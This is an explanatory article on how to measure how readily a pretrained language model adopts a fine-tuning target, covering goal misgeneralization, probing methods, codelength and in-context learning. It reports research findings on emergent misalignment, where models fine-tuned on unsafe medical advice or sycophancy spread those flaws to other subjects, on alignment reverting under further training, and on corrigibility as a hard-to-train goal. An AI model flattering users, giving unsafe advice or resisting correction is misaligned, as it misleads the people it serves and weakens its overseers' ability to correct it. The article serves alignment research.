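# Measuring how natural a training target is for a pretrained model

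## What is being measured, and why it needs a definition

In research on language models, naturalness is how readily a given pretrained model adopts a given behaviour or goal. Some behaviours need little training and generalise far beyond the training examples, while others need heavy training and still turn out subtly wrong. A trainer who could tell which was which in advance would know which goals to attempt and which results to distrust. Researchers have several candidate measures of naturalness, each based on a different idea of what makes a behaviour natural, so the terms need to be defined first.

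A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt x with a desired response y, and training lowers the average of −log p(y | x), which falls as the desired response becomes more probable.

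The model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a vector of activations for each token, called the hidden state, which is commonly thousands of numbers long. If the model uses the fact that a question is about medicine, that fact must be represented somewhere in these vectors.

Fine-tuning can change every weight or very few. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension r is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would train. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share at under 1 percent of a model's parameters.

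The training target is the rule, behaviour or goal that the trainer wants the fine-tuned model to have. It is different from the data, because a data set is a finite list of examples and many rules fit any finite list.

### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of arguments about how hard it would be to give a powerful AI system the goals its makers intend. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds, human and artificial, arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. If so, a trainer who wants a system to keep humans alive only has to refer to a concept the system already has. If not, the trainer has to build the concept from other concepts it has. Suppose the system has "feathers" and "two-legged" but no "human". The trainer could start with Plato's definition and require that the number of featherless bipeds stay above zero. A plucked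 chicken satisfies that condition, so the trainer adds "and not a chicken", then has to find the next exception. The specification keeps growing, whereas one condition would be enough if the system had the concept "human".

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* takes the hopeful view that, if natural abstraction holds, most human concepts can be translated faithfully and fairly briefly into a strong AI's own terms. The essay gives a probability of roughly 10 to 20 percent to the opposite view, which it attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Alignment By Default* adds that a model may predict human values well, and so contain them in some form, while nobody knows how to single them out inside it. On this account, the concept is easy to learn but hard to point to, so a measure that only detects the concept would miss most of the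 difficulty.

Another claim is that some goals are "anti-natural". The usual example is corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction from one's programmers. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* dates the proposal to build it into AI systems to 2014. *I'm sure Eliezer has written about this previously*, a forum discussion, reports Yudkowsky's view at second hand. By its account, he thinks corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human value, but that supervised learning from human-labelled data would still have great trouble finding it, because deference is an unusual way of thinking. On this view, a goal can be short to describe and still hard to train, whereas in the featherless-biped story the only difficulty is the length of the description.

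What makes a goal anti-natural is disputed. Max Harms explains it through selection. General competence favours certain habits of thought, such as tracking scarce resources, so training for a goal that needs contrary habits has to work against that selection. *Simplifying Corrigibility* uses the word for anything that a ranking of end states cannot straightforwardly capture. That definition seems too broad, because it would cover backflips. A robot's final position doesn't show how many it has done, yet rewarding backflips is a workable way to train them. One could reply that such training teaches only a few kinds of backflip, while a system that must not manipulate people has to avoid every kind of manipulation. The reply is reasonable, but the difficulty it describes comes from how well training generalises beyond its examples rather than from the form of the goal, and researchers can test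 that generalisation on current models.

### Three targets

Three small targets make the discussion concrete:

- A: answer cautiously.
- B: answer cautiously only on medical questions.
- C: answer cautiously only when the question has an even number of words.

All three call for the same kind of answer, one that admits uncertainty and refers the reader to a qualified person where a mistake could do harm. They differ only in when the model should give it. In A, the model should always answer this way. In B, it should do so when the question is about a certain subject, one that pretraining text covers at length and that dozens of words indicate. In C, it should do so when the question meets a condition that one line of code can check and that has almost nothing to do with the question's meaning.

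There is also a mathematical reason to expect C to be hard to learn. Adding or deleting one word reverses what C requires, so C resembles PARITY, the function that is true when a string of bits contains an even number of ones. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) study such functions through their average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that flip the output, averaged over all strings of length n. PARITY has the maximum, n. MAJORITY, which is true when ones outnumber zeros, has a value on the order of √n, and a function that reads only the first bit has 1. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer (the architecture of most current language models) computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, tiny changes to its weights produce a much less sensitive function. They argue that this is why training so rarely finds such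 solutions. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, and the effect disappears when the model can write out intermediate steps, so the theorem doesn't prove that C is unlearnable for a twelve-word question. C is still a reasonable example of a target that is short to state but hard to train.

### How a model can pass on B and have learned A

Suppose a trainer wants a model to learn B, caution on medical questions only, and collects 1,000 medical questions with cautious answers. A model that learned A, caution on all questions, would answer them as cautiously as a model that learned B. New medical questions can't distinguish the two, since both models score 100 percent on those as well. The models differ on questions about mending a bicycle, where the model that learned A is still cautious and so gets every answer wrong by the standard of B.

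Here A is a rival of B, meaning another rule that fits the same training data but differs from the target on other inputs. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general case, where two settings of the weights can both do well on the training data but differ on test data. Which one training reaches depends on chance and on the model's inductive biases, its tendencies to learn some rules over others that fit equally well. One of their examples involves no weight changes. They prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with ten dialogues, each about an arithmetic expression with exactly two unknown variables, in which the computer asks for the unknown values and then answers. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknown variables, Gopher asked "What's 6?" The ten dialogues fit the rules "ask for what you do not know" and "ask something before answering"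 equally well.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) constructs example sets in which two features, such as the presence of an animal and an indoor setting, predict the labels equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that training an agent by reward to optimize an objective does not guarantee that the agent will pursue that objective rather than a proxy.

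To teach B rather than A, a developer can add ordinary answers to non-medical questions. This rules out A but leaves subtler rivals, such as "be cautious when the question names a drug". Even when the data distinguish two rules, they may do so too rarely to affect which one the model learns. In a gridworld game, Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth collecting. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples, even though training had rewarded it for some apples and never for shields.

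The closest real case of B learned as A comes from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned five models on flawed answers in one subject and counted how often the same flaw appeared in others. When they taught unsafe advice on medical questions, the rate of unsafe advice on do-it-yourself questions rose linearly with the medical rate (R² = 0.97), after a probit transform that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. For sycophancy, or excessive flattery, the relationship was close to one for one, so a model that flattered 90 percent of the time on legal questions would do so about 90 percent of the time on sports questions. If the trainer had wanted flattery on legal questions only, that model would have handled about one sports question in ten as intended. The result shows which rule the models learned when the data fit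 both A and B. It is not a failed attempt to teach B, because the researchers weren't trying to restrict the flaw to one subject and the data contained no evidence against the broad rule.

That outcome also depends on the training setup and the model. For unsafe advice in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, changing the adapter rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved the slope of the line by at most 0.13, but restricting training to the last three layers lowered it by a median of 0.28. When Mukherjee and colleagues taught unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 and the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Naturalness is therefore always a property of a target and a model together.

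### Fidelity

Fidelity is how far the fine-tuned model follows the target, and not a rival, on inputs where the two disagree. For a target T and a rival R, write D(T, R) for the set of inputs on which they require different answers. Then:

fidelity of the model to T against R = the share of inputs in D(T, R) on which the model answers as T requires.

For B against A, D is the set of non-medical questions, and fidelity is one minus the rate of cautious answers on those questions. For C against A, D is the set of questions with an odd number of words. When there are several rivals, the lowest fidelity is the one to report.

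The formula is not enough on its own, because a model that never answers cautiously scores 100 percent for B against A without having learned anything. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive the pretraining of very small transformers, fixes this by using two kinds of test input. The rule's cue and a surface cue disagree on "conflict" inputs and line up on "agree" inputs. A result on the conflict inputs counts only if the model still solves the agree inputs. For B, the agree inputs are the medical questions.

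*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines both checks into one number called narrowness, which is the rate of the behaviour in the training context minus its average rate in other contexts. Applied to medical and non-medical questions, narrowness is 1 for a perfectly learned B and 0 for a perfectly learned A. The contexts in the paper's experiments are system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, and it is an open question whether subject matter works the same way.

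A single test straight after training is also not enough, because later training can undo the result. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretraining behaviour, quickly at first and then more slowly, and that the pull is stronger in larger models and after more pretraining data. They call this elasticity. Their explanation treats the model as a compressor of all its training data together. When new data arrive, the loss of fit on each older data set is inversely proportional to that set's size, so the fit worsens most on the small fine-tuning set. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes an odd consequence, that more deeply aligned models revert faster because they have moved further from their pretrained state. The proof of elasticity depends on the sizes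 of the data sets and not on what they teach, so it gives no reason to expect B to outlast C when both had equally many examples. Whether B does has to be tested by measuring persistence, which is fidelity measured again after a fixed amount of further training.

That further training must be neutral between A and B. Training on ordinary answers to cookery questions would work against A and reinforce B, so A would look fragile and B durable for reasons that have nothing to do with either. Surface features can also dominate the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of well-behaved examples seemed to erase a harmful behaviour almost at once, but that most of the effect came from differences in response length. With the lengths evened out, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

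The remaining part of fidelity is robustness, which means that the score stays the same after small random changes to the weights or a rewording of the inputs. Hahn and Rofin measure robustness to weight changes as the average squared change in output when a random vector of fixed small length is added to the weights. For a function with outputs of −1 and 1, they prove a lower bound on this quantity for long inputs, close to average sensitivity divided by n. The bound is about 1 for PARITY and about 0 for MAJORITY, where a complete flip of the output is a squared change of 4. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work that finds the same association between low sensitivity and robustness beyond Boolean functions. For C, only paraphrases that keep an even word count even and an odd one odd can test robustness to rewording, because one extra word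 changes what C requires.

### What a measure of naturalness has to do

A trainer needs the score before the fine-tuning run it is meant to forecast. Related forecasts already work fairly well. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied how harmful behaviour spreads from narrow fine-tuning data to unrelated questions. Using the model's hidden states before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, nearer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. This figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because it comes from averages over bins of up to 20 prompts and from the best layer in each case, though the pattern held across many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent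 Misalignment?*, predicted scores for single questions and explained 20 to 50 percent of the variance. They fitted their predictor to models they had already fine-tuned, so it needs finished runs.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to predicting fidelity. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between hidden states under the training prompt and under the default prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, this distance correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three studies predict where a behaviour will spread once a model has it, but not whether a model will acquire a target such as C.

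The score also has to distinguish between targets. A, B and C all involve cautious answering and differ only in the condition, so a score for cautious answering alone would be the same for all three.

The ranking also should not depend on arbitrary settings. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who measure how long a program must be to adapt a model to a task, find no principled way to decide what length counts as short or what performance is good enough, so they plot length against performance without choosing a threshold. Every measure of how much it takes to reach 90 percent has the same problem. If B beats C at 90 percent but loses at 80, the trainer learns little from the ranking.

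Above all, the score has to predict fidelity, in its persistence and robustness as well as on the first test. The candidates are these:

- Probe accuracy is how often a small classifier, reading only hidden states, can tell whether the target's condition holds, and a refinement, extractability, counts the data or bits it needs to do so.
- In-context learnability is how well, and after how many examples, the model follows the target from a prompt alone.
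- Steering-vector efficacy is how much of the target behaviour appears when an experimenter adds a fixed direction to the hidden states at run time.
- Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a stated performance.
- Minimal adapter rank is the smallest LoRA rank that reaches a stated performance.
- Task complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a stated score, given access to the model's weights.

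The score must be available before the fine-tuning run whose outcome it predicts, but measuring sample complexity or minimal rank requires trial fine-tuning runs. These two measures therefore qualify only when the trials take much less compute than the run being predicted.

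## The view that a target is natural if the model already represents it

Probing rests on the view that fine-tuning can quickly use only what a model already computes. To learn B, caution on medical questions only, a model must distinguish medical questions from others and adjust the tone of its answer accordingly. If its hidden states already separate the two, training only has to connect that distinction to tone. Otherwise, the model must also learn to recognise medical questions from the same thousand examples.

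The argument is exact when a trainer freezes the model and trains only a new output layer, such as one that chooses between a cautious and an ordinary answer. The new layer receives only the hidden state, so training it is the same as training a linear probe, and the probe's accuracy is the accuracy the trainer will get. LoRA and full fine-tuning can also change the hidden states, so for them the argument rests on the assumption that a short training run will mostly reuse existing features because new ones take more data to build.

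Models do hold information that their outputs fail to express. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, through pretraining. In Pythia-6.9B, the hidden states encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's own output layer expressed it. In Pythia-1B, the researchers took hidden states from step 1,000 of pretraining and passed them to the output layer from the end of pretraining. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from 0.800 to 0.925, although the states themselves were the same. (The size of this gain depends on how one lines up the coordinates of the two checkpoints.)

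*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap on questions about cause and effect, where a linear readout of the hidden state is much more likely than the model's yes-or-no answer to recover the causal direction that the evidence supports. The readout counts as proof only if it reverses when a minimal edit reverses the causal direction, and if readouts along sham and random directions stay at chance.

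Such gaps do not show that the model loses the information before the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the counterexample of a model that always picks the first of two answers, even though the correct answer can be read exactly from its score for the second. This case is encouraging for a trainer because a small adjustment to the output could correct the model's choices.

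### How a linear probe works

To probe for B's condition, an experimenter would proceed as follows:

1. Collect, say, 1,000 medical and 1,000 non-medical questions, matched for length and style so that neither gives the label away.
2. Run each question through the frozen model and save the hidden state h at the last token, after one chosen layer. The model begins its answer from this token, which has access to the whole question.
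3. Find a vector of weights w and a constant b such that p(medical | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is high for the medical questions and low for the others. Training lowers the average of −log p for the correct label and changes only w and b. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that makes 4,097 trainable numbers.
4. Measure accuracy on new questions, preferably about diseases and hobbies that the training questions left out.
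5. Repeat for the other layers, and use separate data to choose the best one.

With more than two classes, w becomes a matrix with one row per class. High accuracy means that a flat boundary in the space of hidden states separates medical questions from the rest.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

A probe can score well because the hidden states already separate the concept, or because the probe learned the concept from its own training labels. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to predict parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They built the control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every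 sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag.

A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary. With only 10 hidden units, its accuracy was 97.2 percent on the real tags and 80.6 percent on the random ones. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. A probe on ELMo's first layer was more accurate than one on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which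 helps a probe memorise.

The same check is useful for C, caution on questions with an even number of words. Suppose the hidden states record a question's length along a single direction. A linear probe can only split that direction at one point, so it will score near chance at telling even lengths from odd. A probe with a few dozen hidden units can learn a separate answer for each length from 5 to 24 and score close to 100 percent. But it would do just as well if each length had a randomly chosen label, so its selectivity for C would be about zero, and its high accuracy would show only that the model records length.

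Researchers still use the method on recent models and adapt the control to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will produce a correct result when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well using position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

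*Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on selectivity's assumption that nothing in the representation can help with random labels. A probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. Preferring small probes doesn't solve the problem either, since *Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that one can game a probe's accuracy or its simplicity when either is the only criterion.

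Pimentel and colleagues also make a more basic argument. Let S be a text, T a label such as "medical", and R the model's hidden states for that text. The mutual information I(T; R) is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. The model computes R from S, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). Different texts almost never produce exactly the same hidden states, so in principle one could recover S from R. I(T; R) is therefore also at least I(T; S), so the two are equal.

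A question's text determines both whether it is medical and whether its word count is even. As long as different texts produce different hidden states, an ideal probe would predict both facts with 100 percent accuracy, even in a network with random weights. The amount of information in the hidden states therefore cannot measure naturalness. Targets can differ only in how easily that information can be extracted.

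Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a 2018 language model that represents words in context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT contains at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText, but in six of eleven languages the probes extracted slightly less from it. They attribute this to the probes' limited training data. For a trainer who also has limited data, the relevant measure is how much information can be extracted with that data.

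### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of access by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, a sender can encode that label in −log₂ p bits, so the message is short when the probe is confident and correct. The receiver also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes many bits to send.

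Their online code avoids sending the probe at all. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed. The sender transmits the first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode and decode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yⱼ | hⱼ)

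Here n₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of classes. The index i runs over the later blocks and j over the labels in block i. The probe pᵢ₋₁ was trained on all blocks before block i, and hⱼ is the hidden state for label yⱼ.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600, and two concepts that a probe learns at different speeds:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Concept one | Concept two |
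|---|---|---|---|
| first 100 | 0 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits |
| next 100 | 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
| next 200 | 200 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 bits | 200 × 0.7 = 140 bits |
| last 600 | 400 | 600 × 0.1 = 60 bits | 600 × 0.1 = 60 bits |
| total | | 270 bits | 390 bits |

By the last block the probes are equally good, so a comparison of final loss would show no difference between the concepts. But the probe needed more examples to learn concept two, so its labels take 120 more bits to send. Sending the labels uncompressed would take 1,000 bits for either concept.

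The 120-bit gap is a better summary than the ratio of the totals. With 10,000 labels, if both probes stayed at 0.1 bits per label, the totals would be 1,170 and 1,290 bits. The ratio would fall from 1.44 to 1.10, but the gap would still be 120 bits. The total also depends on the blocks and the type of probe, so these must be the same for every target in a comparison.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with this measure. On the model's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, their probe was more accurate on random tags than on real parts of speech (96.3 against 93.7 percent), but the codelength was shorter for the real ones (173 against 302 kilobits). Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a shorter codelength for them. They also compared the trained model with a copy whose upper layers had random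 weights. On a separate part-of-speech data set, the trained model's accuracy on the first of these layers was only about two points higher (97.8 against 95.7 percent), but its online code was about a third shorter (192 against 294 kilobits).

A variational code gives a second estimate by directly counting the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, and a weight that can be imprecise without hurting the predictions takes few bits. The two codes gave similar results. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's lowest layer, it left 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real parts of speech, and 214 and 137 for random tags. These results suggest that the concepts a probe can learn from little data are largely the same ones that a small probe can capture.

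Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, arrive at nearly the same quantity from Bayesian statistics. They start from the reason anyone wants pretrained representations, which is to learn new tasks from fewer examples, and propose to measure that help directly. Their score is the model evidence, the probability that a type of probe P assigned to all the labels before training on any of them:

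p(y | h, P) = ∫ p(y | f) p(f | h, P) df

Here f stands for the probe's outputs, and the integral averages over all the outputs that P allows, weighted by their prior probability. A probe that is too rigid gives the true labels a low probability, and so does one that is too flexible, because it spreads its probability over many other labellings. For each representation, Immer and colleagues take the highest evidence over linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers, at varying strengths of weight decay.

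The chain rule of probability links the evidence to codelength. The probability of 1,000 labels is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. So −log₂ of the evidence is the length of an online code whose blocks contain one label each, with an ideal Bayesian learner as the probe. This removes the arbitrary choice of blocks, though the choice of prior remains.

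In 28 tasks, random representations never scored above pretrained ones. Linear probes seldom scored best on tasks about single words or the grammatical links between them, so a concept can be easy to extract without being linear. The older fastText vectors gave higher evidence than BERT for tense and for every word-level task in Turkish, which builds words from many small parts that fastText represents explicitly. A target is therefore not always more natural for the more capable model. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) criticises such scores for reducing inductive bias to a single number, which cannot test rival explanations of where the bias comes from. This limitation matters more to a trainer who wants to know how to make a target easier than to one who only wants to rank targets.

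### What to probe for

A probe detects whether an input has some property, but a goal is a disposition to act. A model might recognise medical questions perfectly and have no tendency to answer them cautiously. Anyone who scores a target by probing therefore has to choose a concept to stand for it.

For B, the obvious property to probe for is whether the question is medical, and for C, whether its word count is even. For A, the condition always holds, so every label is the same and the code needs almost no bits after the first block. This correctly identifies A's condition as the easiest of the three, but it doesn't show whether the model can express caution. Testing for caution requires a separate probe trained on cautious and ordinary answers.

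One could instead probe for the whole rule by showing the model a question with an answer and labelling the pair by whether the answer obeys the target. For A, a pair is correct whenever the answer is cautious. For B, a pair is correct if the question is medical and the answer is cautious, or if the question is not medical and the answer is not cautious. No linear probe can compute B's label from separate "medical" and "cautious" features, because caution would have to raise the score for medical questions and lower it for others. At best, the probe gets three of the four combinations right. B would then look far less natural than A even in a model that represents both features perfectly.

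This result would be an artefact, because a model that follows B never has to grade pairs. It has to act on the condition when it starts to answer, so probing for the condition at the last token of the question is the better test.

Recent work on trait-like concepts has the same difficulty. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for ambition, envy, investigation and democracy on seven open models from the Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They had GPT-4o write pairs of passages, one with the concept and one without, that shared a sentence structure taken from a library of old books. In one pair, Jake aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah needs her followers to see something. An LLM classifier then labelled every passage, and they kept only the pairs with opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 passages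 per concept.

In Llama-3-8B, probes on the last token were close to 50 percent accurate before the first transformer layer, where the hidden state contains only that token, and well above 50 percent at every later layer. Probes with fewer than 80 parameters still worked well after the hidden states were compressed without using labels for the concept, so it is unlikely that the probes computed the concept themselves. As controls, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on randomised labels and on hidden states from randomised text.

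These probes detect ambition in a passage about Jake, not in Llama itself. A model could represent human ambition in detail without being any easier to make ambitious. The experiment supports only the claim that current models contain representations that training toward such a target could use.

Probing can be defended on the grounds that it only has to find the raw material, because fine-tuning supplies the disposition. Since B and C differ only in their conditions, any difference in how easily a model learns them should come from the conditions, which a probe can compare. An experimenter can also label hidden states by the model's later behaviour instead of by the content of the text, as the chain-of-thought study did when it labelled states by their effect on another run. Similarly, one could label questions by whether the unmodified model already answers them cautiously, and so measure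 how far its current behaviour is from B.

The defence works well for B and C, where the behaviour is familiar and only the condition varies, but less well for corrigibility. It is probably easy for a model to recognise an attempt to correct it, but Yudkowsky reportedly thinks the hard part is getting the model to defer to the correction. If so, a short code for "someone is trying to correct me" would make the target look much more natural than it is.

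### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can also find concepts that play no part in the model's behaviour. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. For one of the networks, the probe scored 82.79 percent when the network had been trained on the past-tense data and 82.93 percent when it had been trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

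Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.07 and 63.75 percent, still above chance and almost equal. In a synthetic task, the networks even encoded a letter that the researchers had scattered at random through the strings, although smaller networks encoded it less. All these networks predate the transformer, but later work has supported the finding.

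Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a concept by deleting it from the model's hidden states and measuring how well the model still predicted words. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. A probe could tell with 85 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common label. Deleting that information did not hurt word prediction, which was 94.0 percent accurate before and 94.2 percent after. Deleting coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deletion hurt word prediction (p = 0.87).

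In those tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's pretraining, deleting the directions that encode the end of a phrase lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the same number of random directions. So BERT seems to make some use of phrase boundaries.

The deletion method was also too destructive for some properties. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. The original method used 779 projections to erase grammatical relations, and this cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 8.7 percent. But the same number of random projections cut it even further, to 4.7 percent. A more selective method, which removes one direction per class, needed only 41 projections and lowered accuracy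 to 79.5 percent, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0. So BERT does use grammatical relations, but far less than the original figures suggested. The retest did not cover phrase boundaries, where the original experiment found no damage. That finding is fairly convincing because an overly destructive method would have exaggerated any damage, though BERT may use a nonlinear version of the information that linear deletion misses.

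Later studies find the same split in transformers:

- *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models trained on strings of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, the distance between brackets and the bracket due to close next, but only the last affected performance. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect.
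- *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave OLMo-2-1B sequences from a random process with an unseen state. A probe could read the correct probabilities for that state from the model, yet intervening on the representation failed to steer the output, even when the researchers replaced the whole hidden state.
- *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds errors in both directions in image models that count objects. Some last-layer states revealed the count but had no effect on the answer. Some middle-layer states changed the answer when the researchers swapped them, although probes could read little about the count from them.

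A good reply is that these experiments test what a model uses now, while the trainer wants to know what it could learn to use. A pretrained model that recognises medical questions, but whose caution doesn't depend on recognising them, is the kind of model one would want to fine-tune on B. Ravichander and colleagues leave room for this reply, because they criticise probing only as a test of what a model relies on and say that it can still show what information is available to a later task.

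The reply holds only if the concept is in a form that training can quickly learn to use. The state that carries it must come early enough to influence the answer, which rules out cases like the counting models, where the last-layer states have no effect on the answer. The concept must also account for enough of the variance in the hidden states. When gradient descent fits a linear layer by squared error, it learns along each principal direction of the hidden states at a rate proportional to the variance in that direction. A concept with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps to learn, a difference that is hidden when a probe is trained until it stops improving.

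*Beyond Decodability* (2026) found such faint concepts in a speech model tuned to identify speakers. It predicted hidden states from known properties, the reverse of what a normal probe does. In the model's top layers, an ordinary probe could read the sounds of the words with fair accuracy, although those sounds explained a negligible part of the variation in the hidden states. A trainer who relies on codelength should therefore give the probe the same unscaled hidden states and the same kind of optimiser as the fine-tuning run, and limit the probe's training steps.

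## The view that a target is natural if the model can pick it up from a prompt

A prompt can test both whether a model recognises medical questions and whether it would answer them cautiously, while a probe may show only the first. An experimenter writes out ten questions with suitable answers, adds an eleventh question, and sees whether the model continues in the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights don't change, so if the model follows the rule, they could already produce that behaviour and the examples only had to select it.

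There is a strong argument for using prompting to measure naturalness. If the model can pick up a target from a prompt, it has the relevant concept in a form that affects its output, whereas a probe can also detect concepts that the model doesn't use. The test needs no training, so a trainer can run it on hundreds of targets before choosing one. And if a page of examples is enough to bring out a behaviour, a modest change to the weights should be enough to make it the default.

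### Learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference

Most documents keep to one subject and style, so a model that predicts them well must infer from the opening what kind of document it is reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model similarly infers the hidden property shared by the examples in a prompt (the "latent concept") and continues accordingly. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older, recurrent architecture) on synthetic text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. Both kinds of network learned from examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them to.

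Suppose a model weighs a target T against a rival R. If the examples e₁, e₂ and so on are independent once the rule is fixed, Bayes' rule gives:

log₂ [P(T | examples) / P(R | examples)] = log₂ [P(T) / P(R)] + Σᵢ log₂ [P(eᵢ | T) / P(eᵢ | R)]

The first term on the right is the log prior odds, and the sum is the evidence. If the prior odds are a million to one against T, the target starts about 20 bits behind, because log₂ 1,000,000 is 19.9. An example that is four times as probable under T as under R adds 2 bits. Ten such examples make the odds about even, and fifteen make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of T. On this account, a target is natural if its prior odds are high, and counting the examples the model needs is a way to measure those odds.

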